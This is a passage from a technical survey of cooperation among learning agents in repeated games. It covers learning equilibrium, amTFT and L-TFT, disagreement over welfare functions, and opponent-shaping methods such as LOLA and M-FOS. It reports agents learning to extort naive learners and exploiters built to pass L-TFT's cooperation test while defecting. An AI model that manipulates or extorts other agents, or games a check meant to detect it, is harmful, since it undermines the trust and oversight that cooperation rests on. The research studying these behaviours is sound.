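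The experiments hid the partner's identity, and many participants could not tell S# from a person. People who know they face a machine may act differently, as they did in the extortion experiments that McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed. The fixed list of messages is also dated, since agents built on language models can now bargain in ordinary sentences.

### Infra-Bayesian haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a 2024 Alignment Forum post by Hanna Gabor, develops an idea of Vanessa Kosoy's. The agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses about the other player and concedes by giving up optimistic ones. A hypothesis can leave part of the other player's behaviour open, and the agent then assumes the worst about that part. This is the infra-Bayesian element. Each hypothesis promises the highest average payoff that the agent could guarantee itself if the hypothesis were true. The agent follows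 three steps:

1. Discard every hypothesis that the match so far has contradicted.
2. Among the rest, find those that promise the most and pick one at random, weighted by how plausible they seemed at the start.
3. Play the best strategy for that hypothesis until the other player contradicts it, then return to step 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the hypothesis that the other player always cooperates promises 4 for defecting, so two copies begin by defecting. This immediately contradicts the hypothesis, and they move on to hypotheses that promise less, eventually reaching ones that promise 3, such as "after I play this sequence of moves, the other player will cooperate for as long as I do". The post calls the sequence a password. The copies' passwords need not match, but they have to end in the same round. Each copy then starts cooperating, sees the other cooperate as predicted and has no reason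 to stop.

The post proves that as an agent becomes more patient, its average payoff approaches or exceeds the payoff guaranteed by any true hypothesis in its set. The proof assumes that no hypothesis allows the agent to make an irreversible mistake, which excludes the hypothesis that the opponent plays grim trigger. The set always includes the hypothesis that the other player might do anything, which is always true. This hypothesis guarantees the payoff that the agent's best single action secures against any opponent, so the rule is safe in the prisoner's dilemma.

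Cooperation between copies remains unproved. The post gives an informal argument that two-player haggling usually ends near an efficient outcome, or with one player getting only what it can guarantee itself. In a review of the post, Kosoy wrote that "there is not even a rigorous conjecture at present" and noted that haggling resembles Crandall and Goodrich's aspiration-based algorithms.

With three players, even the informal argument fails. In one example, Alice, Bob and Charlie could receive 3, 3 and 1. But if Alice and Bob both lower their demands to 2, they can secure 2 each without Charlie, who then gets nothing. The haggling stops there, although all three would have received more from the 3, 3 and 1 split.

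### Speed and opponents that never concede

| Rule | Two copies in the prisoner's dilemma | Against a constant defector | Payoffs it must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing, λ = 0.99 | Cooperate after about 70 rounds | Defects for good after about 195 rounds | Its own |
| SALT | Usually slower than satisficing | At least 1 per round in the long run | Its own |
| S++ | Cooperate within 100 rounds | At least 1 per round in the long run | Both players', but tolerates errors |
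| Haggling | Expected to cooperate, with no proven time limit | Approaches at least 1 per round | Its own |

The satisficing rule's speed depends on λ. At λ = 0.999, the aspirations take almost 600 rounds to fall from 4 to 3, instead of 60. In simulations by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, after 100 rounds a satisficing rule still earned about as much as random play, and S++ was the only one of eight algorithms whose copies had reached mutual cooperation. S++ can be slower in other games. In Chicken, each copy first tries to make the other yield, and they sometimes take more than 50 rounds to stop trying.

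Haggling could take far longer. The proof limits the total loss to 3HN²R points, where H is the number of hypotheses, N the largest number of states in any of them and R the range of payoffs. With 1,000 hypotheses of up to 10 states and a range of 4, the limit is 1.2 million points. Actual losses could be much smaller than this worst case.

Against a constant defector, a satisficing agent loses nearly 100 points in total, about half a point per round, while its aspiration falls from 4 to 1. After that, it defects as well and loses nothing more. In Chicken, its aspiration falls in exactly the same way against a player who always dares, but its best response there is to yield. Like MetaStrategy, it then gets 1 point per round while the other player gets 4.

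S++ also learns to yield to Bully. The filter can delay this, because the experts that do best against Bully often have low potential. In Crandall's tests, EEE++ did worse against Bully over the first 100 rounds than the same algorithm without the filter. Bully still wins in the end because it never lowers its demand. Similarly, according to the haggling post, a player who gives up ambitious hypotheses slightly faster than the other will probably get the smaller share, so an owner could gain by deploying an agent that concedes more slowly.

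## Choosing a learning algorithm as a move in a game

If an agent that concedes more slowly ends up with the larger share, owners have a reason to deploy agents that concede slowly. The owners are then playing their own game, in which each owner's move is the learning rule it deploys and its payoff is what its agent earns. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, call this the learning game and the agents' game the base game.

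### Why convergence is not enough

Much research on learning in games studies whether copies of a learning rule converge to a Nash equilibrium of the base game. *Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) traces this question to game theorists who wanted to explain how people come to play equilibria and could assume that people all learn in much the same way. Designers of artificial agents choose their rules deliberately and separately, so they also have to ask whether an agent's owner would gain by choosing a different rule.

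In the game with Up and Down from the discussion of regret, two learners that best-respond to each other's past play settle on Down and Left, the only equilibrium of a single round. The row player's owner would earn 3 instead of 2 by deploying an agent that always plays Up. So the two learning rules are not in equilibrium in the learning game, even though they converge to an equilibrium of the base game.

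*Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (Bajaj, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio of the most an owner can earn by abandoning a rule to what it earns by keeping it. In this example the ratio is at least 3/2. The paper proves that the ratio has no upper limit for fictitious play or for regret matching, a no-regret rule that favours the actions that would have earned the most in past rounds. The same example shows why this is true of fictitious play. If we add 100 to both of the row player's payoffs under Right, Down is still dominant and the learners still end up at 2, but constant Up now earns 103.

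Stronger regret guarantees don't solve the problem. A learner has no swap regret if it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another throughout the match. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that in almost every game whose equilibria all involve randomizing, at least one owner can do significantly better by replacing such a learner with a fixed strategy that, like Bully, is chosen with the opponent's best response in mind.

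Owners may also care about what happens before the learners converge. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) models two firms whose pricing programs reach the competitive outcome whatever their learning rates, so the firms choose the rates based on the profits they make before then.

### Learning equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz require the learning rules themselves to be in equilibrium. Write U₁(G, π, ρ) for the long-run average payoff of player 1 in game G when player 1 uses rule π and player 2 uses rule ρ. The two rules form a learning equilibrium if, for all alternative rules π′ and ρ′,

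U₁(G, π′, ρ) ≤ U₁(G, π, ρ) and U₂(G, π, ρ′) ≤ U₂(G, π, ρ).

This has to hold for every game G with the given actions and range of payoffs, because the agents don't know at the start which game they are playing.

An efficient learning equilibrium must also work quickly. For any margin ε and probability of failure δ, the number of rounds it needs, T, must grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of actions. After T rounds, two agents that follow the rules must each average at least their payoff in some Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, minus ε. If one agent deviates, then T rounds later the deviation must have raised that agent's average payoff by no more than ε, except with probability δ.

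Brafman and Tennenholtz construct such a pair for two players with k actions each who see each other's moves and payoffs:

1. Player 1 plays each of its actions k times in a row, while player 2 runs through all of its actions k times. After k² rounds, both have seen every outcome.
2. Both compute the same equilibrium of the game, which they now know, and play it.
3. If one player departs from this plan at any point, the other stops pursuing its own payoff and minimises the deviator's.

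If a player deviates during the first step, the punisher has to act before knowing the deviator's payoffs. The punisher assumes that the deviator would earn nothing in any outcome that has not yet occurred, plays the strategy that would keep the deviator's payoff lowest if this were true, and corrects the assumption whenever a new outcome occurs. This assumption can be wrong at most k² times.

In the prisoner's dilemma, exploration takes four rounds and earns each copy 3 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 8 points. The copies then settle on mutual defection, the only equilibrium of the single round, and earn 1 each per round forever. This meets the definition, which requires only that equilibrium's payoff. But by the folk theorem, the threat of punishment could also sustain mutual cooperation, which earns each copy 3 per round. With this target, the rule cooperates with its copy and earns 1 per round against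 a permanent defector once it detects the deviation.

Punishment can conflict with safety in other games. In Chicken, an agent can punish a player who always dares only by daring as well, which earns both of them 0, whereas yielding would guarantee the agent 1. A rule that punishes makes Bully unprofitable to deploy, unlike MetaStrategy, which yields. But whenever somebody deploys Bully anyway, the owner of the punishing rule earns less than it would have by yielding.

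Bajaj and colleagues add detection and punishment to fictitious play and regret matching. When two copies of a modified rule play each other, they keep the properties of the original rule. Neither owner can gain by switching to another rule if punishment leaves a deviator no better off than self-play does. Familiar learning rules can therefore become learning equilibria without learning to cooperate, since fictitious play still defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

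The copies also need to agree on an outcome. If they choose the one with the highest total payoff, a player may get less than its security value. Suppose player 2 alone decides between an outcome worth 2 to player 1 and 1 to itself, and another worth 4 and 0. The second has the higher total, but no threat can make player 2 accept 0 when it can guarantee itself 1. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore allow side payments. Their proof sketch sets the payment at half the surplus over the two security values, but here that is only 0.5, which still leaves player 2 with less than 1. A payment of 1.5 would work, because it leaves each player with its security value plus half the surplus. If the agents cannot pay each other, they can aim for the egalitarian division, as the copies in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* do.

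### When owners can misstate their payoffs

The construction fails if the agents see each other's moves but only their own payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this with two games that look the same to player 1:

| Outcome | Player 1, both games | Player 2, first game | Player 2, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Top, right | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Bottom, left | 5 | 11 | −100 |
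| Bottom, right | 1 | 10 | 500 |

The only equilibrium is top left in the first game and bottom right in the second. An efficient learning equilibrium would have to lead to each game's equilibrium. But in the first game, player 2 can behave as it would in the second. Player 1 can't tell the difference, so they end up at bottom right, where player 2 gets 10 instead of 9 and player 1 gets 1 instead of 6.

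The problem is worse for rules that, like satisficing, use only the player's own actions and payoffs. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) consider rules of this kind whose copies reach the highest total payoff in every game where each group of players can affect someone outside the group. They prove that no such rule is safe from an owner who switches to a different rule.

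Shah and Marden's proof uses only a prisoner's dilemma. Under the standard payoffs, two copies of the algorithm reach mutual cooperation, which has the highest total payoff, 6. Suppose one owner intercepts the payoffs on their way to its agent and replaces every 4, the payoff for defecting alone, with a 10. The two agents then behave as they would if that payoff really were 10. The highest total in that game is 10, so the altered agent defects while the other cooperates, and its owner collects 4 per round instead of 3 without writing a new algorithm. Shah and Marden suggest that a robust rule may need communication or coordination, because agents with so little information cannot detect a deviator.

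### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

In the games discussed so far, defection is a single recognisable move. In a video game or a negotiation, cooperation is a long series of moves, and many different series may be equally cooperative. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduces a version of tit for tat for such settings, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). In a Markov game, the players' moves also change the situation they face next.

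The agent prepares by playing against itself. It trains a cooperative policy to maximise the two players' total reward and a defecting policy with each side maximising its own. When it meets another agent, it proceeds as follows:

1. Begin with the cooperative policy.
2. If the partner makes a move that the cooperative policy would not have made, simulate the game with and without this move, estimate how much the partner gained from it, and add the gain to a running total.
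3. Once the total passes a threshold, play the defecting policy for k steps. Choose k so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1. Then reset the total and return to cooperation.

Under the standard payoffs, a lone defection gains one point and each round of mutual defection loses two. With a threshold of zero and α below 2, one round of punishment is enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, but a permanent defector can still exploit the agent in every other round. The agent averages 0.5 against it, as win-stay lose-shift does. Punishing for nine rounds at a time would raise this to 0.9. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge the weakness and suggest increasing α after each punishment, which would make the exploited rounds increasingly rare.

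They tested the design in two games. In Coins, two players move around a grid and earn 1 point for each coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. The second game is a version of Pong in which scoring earns 1 point and costs the other player 2, so the players do best by hitting the ball gently back and forth. The strategies included a version of grim trigger that defects forever after any move its cooperative policy would not have made. Each cell gives the result for Coins and then for Pong:

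| Strategy | Payoff with a copy | Payoff against a defector, minus what a defector would earn there | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68, −1 | −58, −18 | −41, −14 |
| Always defecting | 2, −7 | 0, 0 | −58, −19 |
| Grim trigger | 2, −7 | 0, 0 | −59, −18 |
| amTFT | 63, −2 | −16, −1 | 33, 2.5 |

amTFT was the only strategy that did well with its copy and made cooperation pay for its partner. Its losses to defectors were small in Pong and more noticeable in Coins. Grim trigger failed because it treated harmless differences, such as another route to the same coin, as defections. amTFT looks at what the partner gains, so it ignores moves that change nothing.

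Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish agents against fixed partners in Coins. The agents learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but they learned to cooperate with amTFT, which raised both players' payoffs. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat this test in Pong because training was unstable.

### Learning tit-for-tat

amTFT learns its policies before the match. If agents go on learning after their owners have deployed them, an uncooperative move may only mean that the other agent has not yet learned to cooperate. Clifton and Riché therefore ask whether the other agent is learning to cooperate, and punish it if it isn't. Their rule, learning tit-for-tat or L-TFT, starts from a welfare function, a formula that scores each combination of payoffs. The experiments used the sum of the two payoffs. The aim is a learning equilibrium that also maximises this function.

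An L-TFT agent trains a cooperative policy on the sum of both agents' rewards and a punishing policy on the negative of the other agent's reward. It also keeps two models of the other agent. One assumes that the other agent is learning to maximise the same sum, with some unknown amount of random exploration. The other is flexible enough to fit whatever the agent has recently done. If the flexible model explains the moves clearly better, L-TFT concludes that the other agent is not learning to maximise the sum and punishes it for one episode of 20 steps. L-TFT announces the punishment so that a copy does not mistake it for a defection and retaliate.

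In both the prisoner's dilemma and Coins, copies of L-TFT learned to cooperate. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that simulates L-TFT's test and defects whenever it expects to pass. The exploiter also ended up cooperating when it knew how strict the test was. L-TFT punished an ordinary selfish learner effectively but earned little itself in the process.

A stricter test makes L-TFT harder to exploit but causes it to punish more innocent copies. Experiments on this choice used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 4,000 steps, two copies with the most lenient test averaged −1.11 each, and two with the strictest averaged −1.28 and −1.20. An exploiter that correctly expected the most lenient test averaged −0.98, while L-TFT averaged −1.41. An exploiter that expected the most lenient test but faced the strictest averaged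 −1.81.

Clifton and Riché computed an equilibrium for owners choosing among these settings. In it, the owner who is free to deploy an exploiter does so 12% of the time. This figure is rough because each average behind it comes from ten runs and has a standard error of up to 0.1. All pairings were cooperating by the end of the matches, so exploitation was a problem only in the early rounds.

### When two fair rules disagree

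amTFT and L-TFT both assume that the two sides share one idea of cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich say openly that they leave aside how to split the gains. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study agents whose designers have different views of a fair split.

In their simplest example, recast here as a choice of contract, two agents each sign contract A or contract B in every round and earn nothing unless they sign the same one:

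| | Player 2 signs A | Player 2 signs B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 signs A** | 4 for player 1, 1 for player 2 | 0 each |
| **Player 1 signs B** | 0 each | 2 each |

Three well-known welfare functions rank different plans highest. The utilitarian function is the sum of the payoffs, which is highest under A, at 5 against 4 under B. The egalitarian function is the smaller payoff, which is highest under B, at 2 against 1 under A. The Nash function is the product of the payoffs, which is highest when the players toss a shared coin. The coin toss gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, while each contract alone gives a product of 4. Swapping the two players' payoffs does not change the value of any of these functions.

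If player 1's agent is utilitarian and player 2's is egalitarian, one signs A, the other signs B, and both get 0, which is less than their security values. Player 1 could guarantee itself an average of 4/3 by signing A a third of the time, and player 2 could guarantee itself an average of 2/3 by signing A two-thirds of the time.

Punishment doesn't help. Suppose each agent treats the other's signature as a deviation and switches to the fixed action that hurts the other most. Player 1 then signs A and player 2 signs B, as before, so both still get nothing. If they randomise their punishments, as Brafman and Tennenholtz's rule can, they average 4/3 and 2/3, and each would do better under either contract.

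amTFT does not punish in this game. Player 2 gives up a point by signing B while player 1 signs A, so player 1's agent sees no gain to punish. It also has no way of responding, and the two go on missing each other.

In a more complex game, amTFT does misclassify the other norm as defection. Stastny and colleagues changed Coins so that the players can pick up some coins only together, and these coins benefit one player more than the other. Other coins belong to a single player. A utilitarian pair always collects the joint coins, while an inequality-averse pair sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take one of its own coins. A utilitarian amTFT agent counts some of these moves as defections and punishes them.

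Stastny and colleagues scored each pairing from 0, for a complete breakdown, to 1, for the best result under either welfare function. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which role. The higher score is probably because a utilitarian agent in the disadvantaged role never claims compensation, so its partner has nothing to punish. In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coins, which have a single obvious form of cooperation, separately trained agents usually still cooperated.

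Unequal positions also mattered in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026), which simulated firms that each choose a pretrained pricing policy and a rule for updating it. With equal costs, all three types of algorithm tested had equilibria with prices above the competitive level. Unequal costs made such pricing much rarer among firms that used Q-learning. The simulations do not show whether disagreement about the split was the cause.

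### Agreeing on a welfare function

Copies that share a welfare function avoid this failure, but their owners first have to agree on the function. Clifton and Riché consider it ideal for owners to agree before deploying their agents. In some markets a third party could choose for them. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (2012) studies auctions in which an organiser supplies the learning algorithms, and requires that bidders have no reason to replace them.

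Owners can easily agree in symmetric games. If one contract gave the players 3 and 2 and the other gave them 2 and 3, every impartial welfare function would select a fair coin toss. In the asymmetric example, player 1's owner gets 4 under the utilitarian function and 2 under the egalitarian one, while player 2's owner gets 1 or 2, so the owners want different functions. They might still agree if they don't know which role their agents will have. An owner whose agents play each role equally often averages 2.5 under the utilitarian function, 2.25 under the Nash function and 2 under the egalitarian one.

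An agreed function also gives owners a reason to misstate their payoffs. Player 2's owner could multiply its reported payoffs by five, so that A appears to be worth 4 to player 1 and 5 to player 2, and B to be worth 2 and 10. The utilitarian function would then select B. Rescaling does not change the Nash function's result, but the owner could instead claim that A is worth only 0.1 to player 2. The Nash function would then select B about 97% of the time. Clifton and Riché say that perhaps their most restrictive assumption is that agents know each other's rewards.

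### Accepting more than one

Stastny and colleagues propose agents that accept a set of welfare functions. In their version of amTFT, an agent starts with one function from its set. If the other agent appears to be following a different function in the set, the agent picks again at random, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions. In the contract game, two agents that both accept the utilitarian and the egalitarian function would follow different functions for one round on average before matching by chance. In the modified Coins, agents that accepted both functions scored 0.91 with each other. Having an agent that accepted both in the second role raised the score with a utilitarian partner from 0.12 to 0.69, still below the 0.82 of two utilitarian agents.

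The sets have to overlap, and each owner is tempted to make its own set smaller. Suppose that each owner in the contract game either insists on its preferred function or accepts both. The expected payoffs per round, once the agents have settled, are:

| | Owner 2 insists on egalitarian | Owner 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 insists on utilitarian** | 0 each | 4 for owner 1, 1 for owner 2 |
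| **Owner 1 accepts both** | 2 each | 3 for owner 1, 1.5 for owner 2 |

This has the structure of Chicken. If both owners accept both functions, either one gains by insisting. In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, one owner insists and the other gives in. In the mixed equilibrium, each owner insists with probability 1/3, so on average one match in nine leaves both with nothing.

Stastny and colleagues prove that some of this loss is unavoidable without an agreement. Suppose that two utilitarian rules are in equilibrium with each other, and so are two egalitarian ones. When player 1's rule is utilitarian and player 2's is egalitarian, player 1 can't average more than the 2 it gets when both rules are egalitarian. Otherwise, player 1's owner could gain by switching from the egalitarian rule to the utilitarian one, and the egalitarian pair would not be in equilibrium. By the same reasoning,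 player 2 can't average more than the 1 it gets when both rules are utilitarian. Even the best possible result, 2 and 1, leaves one player worse off than under either contract and the other no better off. A rule flexible enough to do better against different rules is no longer in equilibrium with its copy, because an owner could gain by deploying a more stubborn agent against it.

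## Learners that influence how the other side learns

A stubborn agent gains from a flexible one only because the flexible one adapts. Bully exploits this with a fixed strategy. An agent that is still learning can also exploit it, by changing its own strategy partly to influence what the other agent learns next. Researchers call this opponent shaping. It can lead two copies to cooperate without a programmed plan or punishment, but it also lets an agent extort weaker learners.

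### Why naive learners defect

A naive learner improves its own payoff as if the other agent were not learning. It usually does this by gradient ascent, shifting its parameters in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. The agents in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations learned this way, with two parameters each. These were p, the probability of cooperating after the other agent has cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after it has defected. Under the standard payoffs, an agent gains by cooperating more only if the other agent's p − q is above 1/3.

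Suppose two copies start by choosing at random, with p = q = 1/2. Neither reciprocates, so both become less cooperative, at first lowering p and q equally. As defection becomes more common, q matters more often than p and falls faster, so the copies begin to reciprocate, but not enough. If they learn in very small steps, q reaches 0 while p is still about 0.29, and p − q never reaches 1/3. From then on, both defect in every round.

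Some simple learners cooperate even though they ignore the fact that the other side is learning. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) had Q-learning algorithms of this kind, with a memory of one to three rounds, play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms cooperated only where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and more often where it was also the less risky choice. Many learned tit for tat or win-stay lose-shift, and hardly any learned grim trigger.

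### Adding the other agent's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a rule known as LOLA, which looks one learning step ahead. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' parameters, V₁ and V₂ for their expected payoffs, and Δθ₂ for agent 2's next learning step. A naive agent 1 tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after agent 2 has learned. The update follows in three steps, where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂:

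1. For a small learning step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) is approximately V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁.
2. Assume that agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η, so that Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂.
3. Take the gradient with respect to θ₁, treating ∇₂V₁ as fixed. With a step size of δ, agent 1 then changes its parameters by

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the naive update. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ measures which changes in agent 2's strategy would benefit agent 1, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1 can make those changes more beneficial to agent 2.

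For the two copies that start with p = q = 1/2, the updates are:

| Learning rule | Change in p | Change in q |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.5δ | −0.5δ |
| LOLA | (4.5η − 0.5)δ | −(4.5η + 0.5)δ |

If η is greater than 1/9, a LOLA agent becomes more likely to cooperate after cooperation and less likely to cooperate after defection, which moves it towards tit for tat. If η is smaller, the naive term dominates and the agent becomes less likely to cooperate in both cases.

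Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 to a lone defector and −3 to the agent it exploits. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit for tat, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. Another experiment included second-order LOLA, which assumes that the other agent uses ordinary LOLA. The average payoffs to the agent on the left were:

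| | vs naive learner | vs LOLA | vs second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |

Second-order LOLA earned −1.17 against LOLA. If these three rules are the only options, an owner whose agent faces LOLA therefore does best by deploying LOLA too, and two LOLA agents are in a learning equilibrium for this game. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an opponent that searches more widely than gradient methods could exploit LOLA.

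The exact version of LOLA also needs the other agent's parameters and payoffs, which a rival owner has little reason to share. In Coins, pairs of LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the rate for naive learners, which took coins regardless of colour.

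### When both agents use LOLA

Each LOLA agent assumes that the other is a naive learner, which is false in self-play. This causes a problem in the Tandem game, where two players each pick a number, lose the square of the total, and gain twice their own number. Two naive learners settle on a total of 1, and if their numbers are equal, each breaks even. With a step size of 0.1, two LOLA agents that start with equal numbers settle on a total of about 1.31, and each loses 0.41. Each raises its number because it expects the other to lower its own, as a naive learner would. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes the failure to these attempts to force the other side to comply, and proposes a modified rule that keeps LOLA's shaping term and adds a term that the original left out.

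Second-order LOLA only moves the mistake up a level, because its copy is not an ordinary LOLA agent. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, asked what happens if the levels continue forever. If the updates converge, they reach a pair of update rules f₁ and f₂ in which each agent predicts the other correctly:

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = α∇₁[V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))],

and likewise for f₂, where α is the step size. The updates don't always converge. In the Tandem game with a step size of 1, they roughly double with each level. COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, skips the levels. It trains two neural networks, one for each agent's update, until they come as close as possible to satisfying both equations.

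Both agents can lose even when each correctly predicts the other's next step, because each still tries to influence that step to its own advantage. In the Tandem game with a step size of 0.1, one pair of updates that satisfies the equations leads to a total of 1.17, and each player loses 0.20. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates can move agents away from outcomes where naive learners would stay. This refuted the earlier idea that LOLA fails in this way because its agents misjudge each other.

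COLA did better in the prisoner's dilemma. When the look-ahead rate (the step size an agent attributes to the other) was 1, two COLA agents learned a noisy version of tit for tat and earned close to the highest possible total. At a rate of 0.03, every algorithm in the comparison learned to defect, as the small-η case above would suggest.

### Shaping over longer periods and at lower cost

LOLA and COLA look only one step ahead and need to calculate how the other agent's learning responds to their own parameters. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced M-FOS, which avoids both limits by treating learning as a game. Each move in this game is a strategy for the next match, and the payoff is what that strategy earns. M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequences of strategies lead the other agent to learn behavior that benefits M-FOS.

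M-FOS learned to extort other learning rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports that it earned more than the mutual-cooperation payoff of −1 against every rule tested except its own copy. It averaged −0.71 even against an opponent that saw its next strategy and had time to find a near-best response. It also exploited LOLA, so an owner who expects to meet LOLA can gain by deploying M-FOS, which means two LOLA agents are no longer in equilibrium once M-FOS is available. Copies of M-FOS cooperated with each other, but only after a training schedule that started with naive partners and gradually replaced them with copies.

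Later methods made shaping require less computation. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the other agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's expected payoff, so it favours actions with a high Q. An agent can then shape the other by changing the payoffs of the other's actions. For example, if agent 1 defects more often after agent 2 has defected, agent 2's Q for defection falls, so agent 2 defects less.

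Two copies of LOQA averaged 0.3 in the game Coins, where unconditional cooperators averaged 0.35. Against an agent that always defected, LOQA averaged −0.05, slightly below the average of 0 when both players take every coin they can. POLA, an improved form of LOLA, did about as well against the defector, averaging −0.03, but took eight hours to train, compared with two for LOQA. During training, LOQA played against itself and earlier versions of itself. Without either kind of opponent, it cooperated less with its copies and lost more to the defector.

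*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reduces shaping to a small change in a standard learning rule. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average play. An ordinary learner makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Here agent 1 replaces its advantage A₁ in round t with

A₁(t) + βγ[γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + ...]A₂(t),

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage, γ the discount factor and β the weight given to shaping. If agent 1 has been doing well, it favours actions that benefit agent 2. If it has been doing badly, it favours actions that harm agent 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, this produces something close to tit for tat.

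*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) notes that the method also works with more than two agents, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models. Research on new shaping rules continued into November 2026 with *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026).

### How mutual extortion becomes cooperation

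In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain why agents that extort everyone else cooperate with each other. They use a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma in which agents remember one round. They call an agent learning-aware if it takes the other agent's learning into account.

The best reply to a naive learner is extortion, which means rewarding the learner just enough that it keeps learning to cooperate, while taking the larger share of the gains. A learning-aware agent that always defects soon earns very little, because the naive learner defects too. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents discover extortion even when they start out always defecting.

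When two extortioners meet, each one's strategy rewards the other for cooperating. The extortion strategy with χ = 3 described earlier has p = 0.6 and q = 0. Two copies of it defect forever if neither changes. But p − q is 0.6, above the threshold of 1/3, so each copy can gain by cooperating more. If both follow their naive gradients in small steps, they end up at p = 1 and q = 0.4, which is generous tit for tat, and both cooperate in every round. The same learning process led to mutual defection when both copies started by choosing at random.

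Meulemans and colleagues observed the same change in agents that kept trying to shape each other. But the agents first had to learn extortion, which required naive partners. In groups with both naive and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware ones learned to cooperate with each other. Groups with only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because no agent could observe how its behaviour changed what another one learned.

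This also explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates the other agent taking one or more naive learning steps from its current strategy. If it simulates only a few steps, the simulated strategy stays close to that of a real LOLA agent, so the agent learns both to shape naive learners and to respond to another shaper. If it simulates many, it learns only to extort. In the experiments, LOLA agents that looked many steps ahead earned little when playing each other, though one that looked 20 steps ahead could still extort a new naive learner. Adding a naive gradient to the update made such agents do better with each other again.

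Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG, a learning-aware policy gradient, to go beyond games with exact formulas. A policy gradient makes an action more likely if high payoffs followed it. COALA-PG counts payoffs from later matches as well as the current one, because an action can change what the other agent learns between matches. Naive learners usually update after a batch of parallel matches, so COALA-PG averages the later payoffs over the whole batch. It does not require a model of the other agent's learning rule.

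With COALA-PG, agents that remembered many matches extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. The same networks defected when trained with the M-FOS rule. COALA-PG also led to cooperation in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river.

### Learning within a single match

The mechanism described so far needs some agents that learn quickly and others that learn slowly while observing them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that one agent can do both. It uses sequence models, which are neural networks that predict what comes next from everything that came before. Such a model can adapt to an opponent within a match without changing its parameters, while training changes the parameters more slowly between matches.

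The agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for the agent it exploited. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agents did not know which kind of opponent they faced.

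Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. The first was A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. The second was their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI). A PPI agent predicts actions, observations and payoffs, simulates the next 15 rounds for each possible move and shifts its choice towards the move that does better. It then retrains on all the matches collected so far. Before it played against another learner, it trained on 200,000 matches between random fixed strategies.

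With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over 10 runs with different random seeds. Two changes to the set-up made them defect instead:

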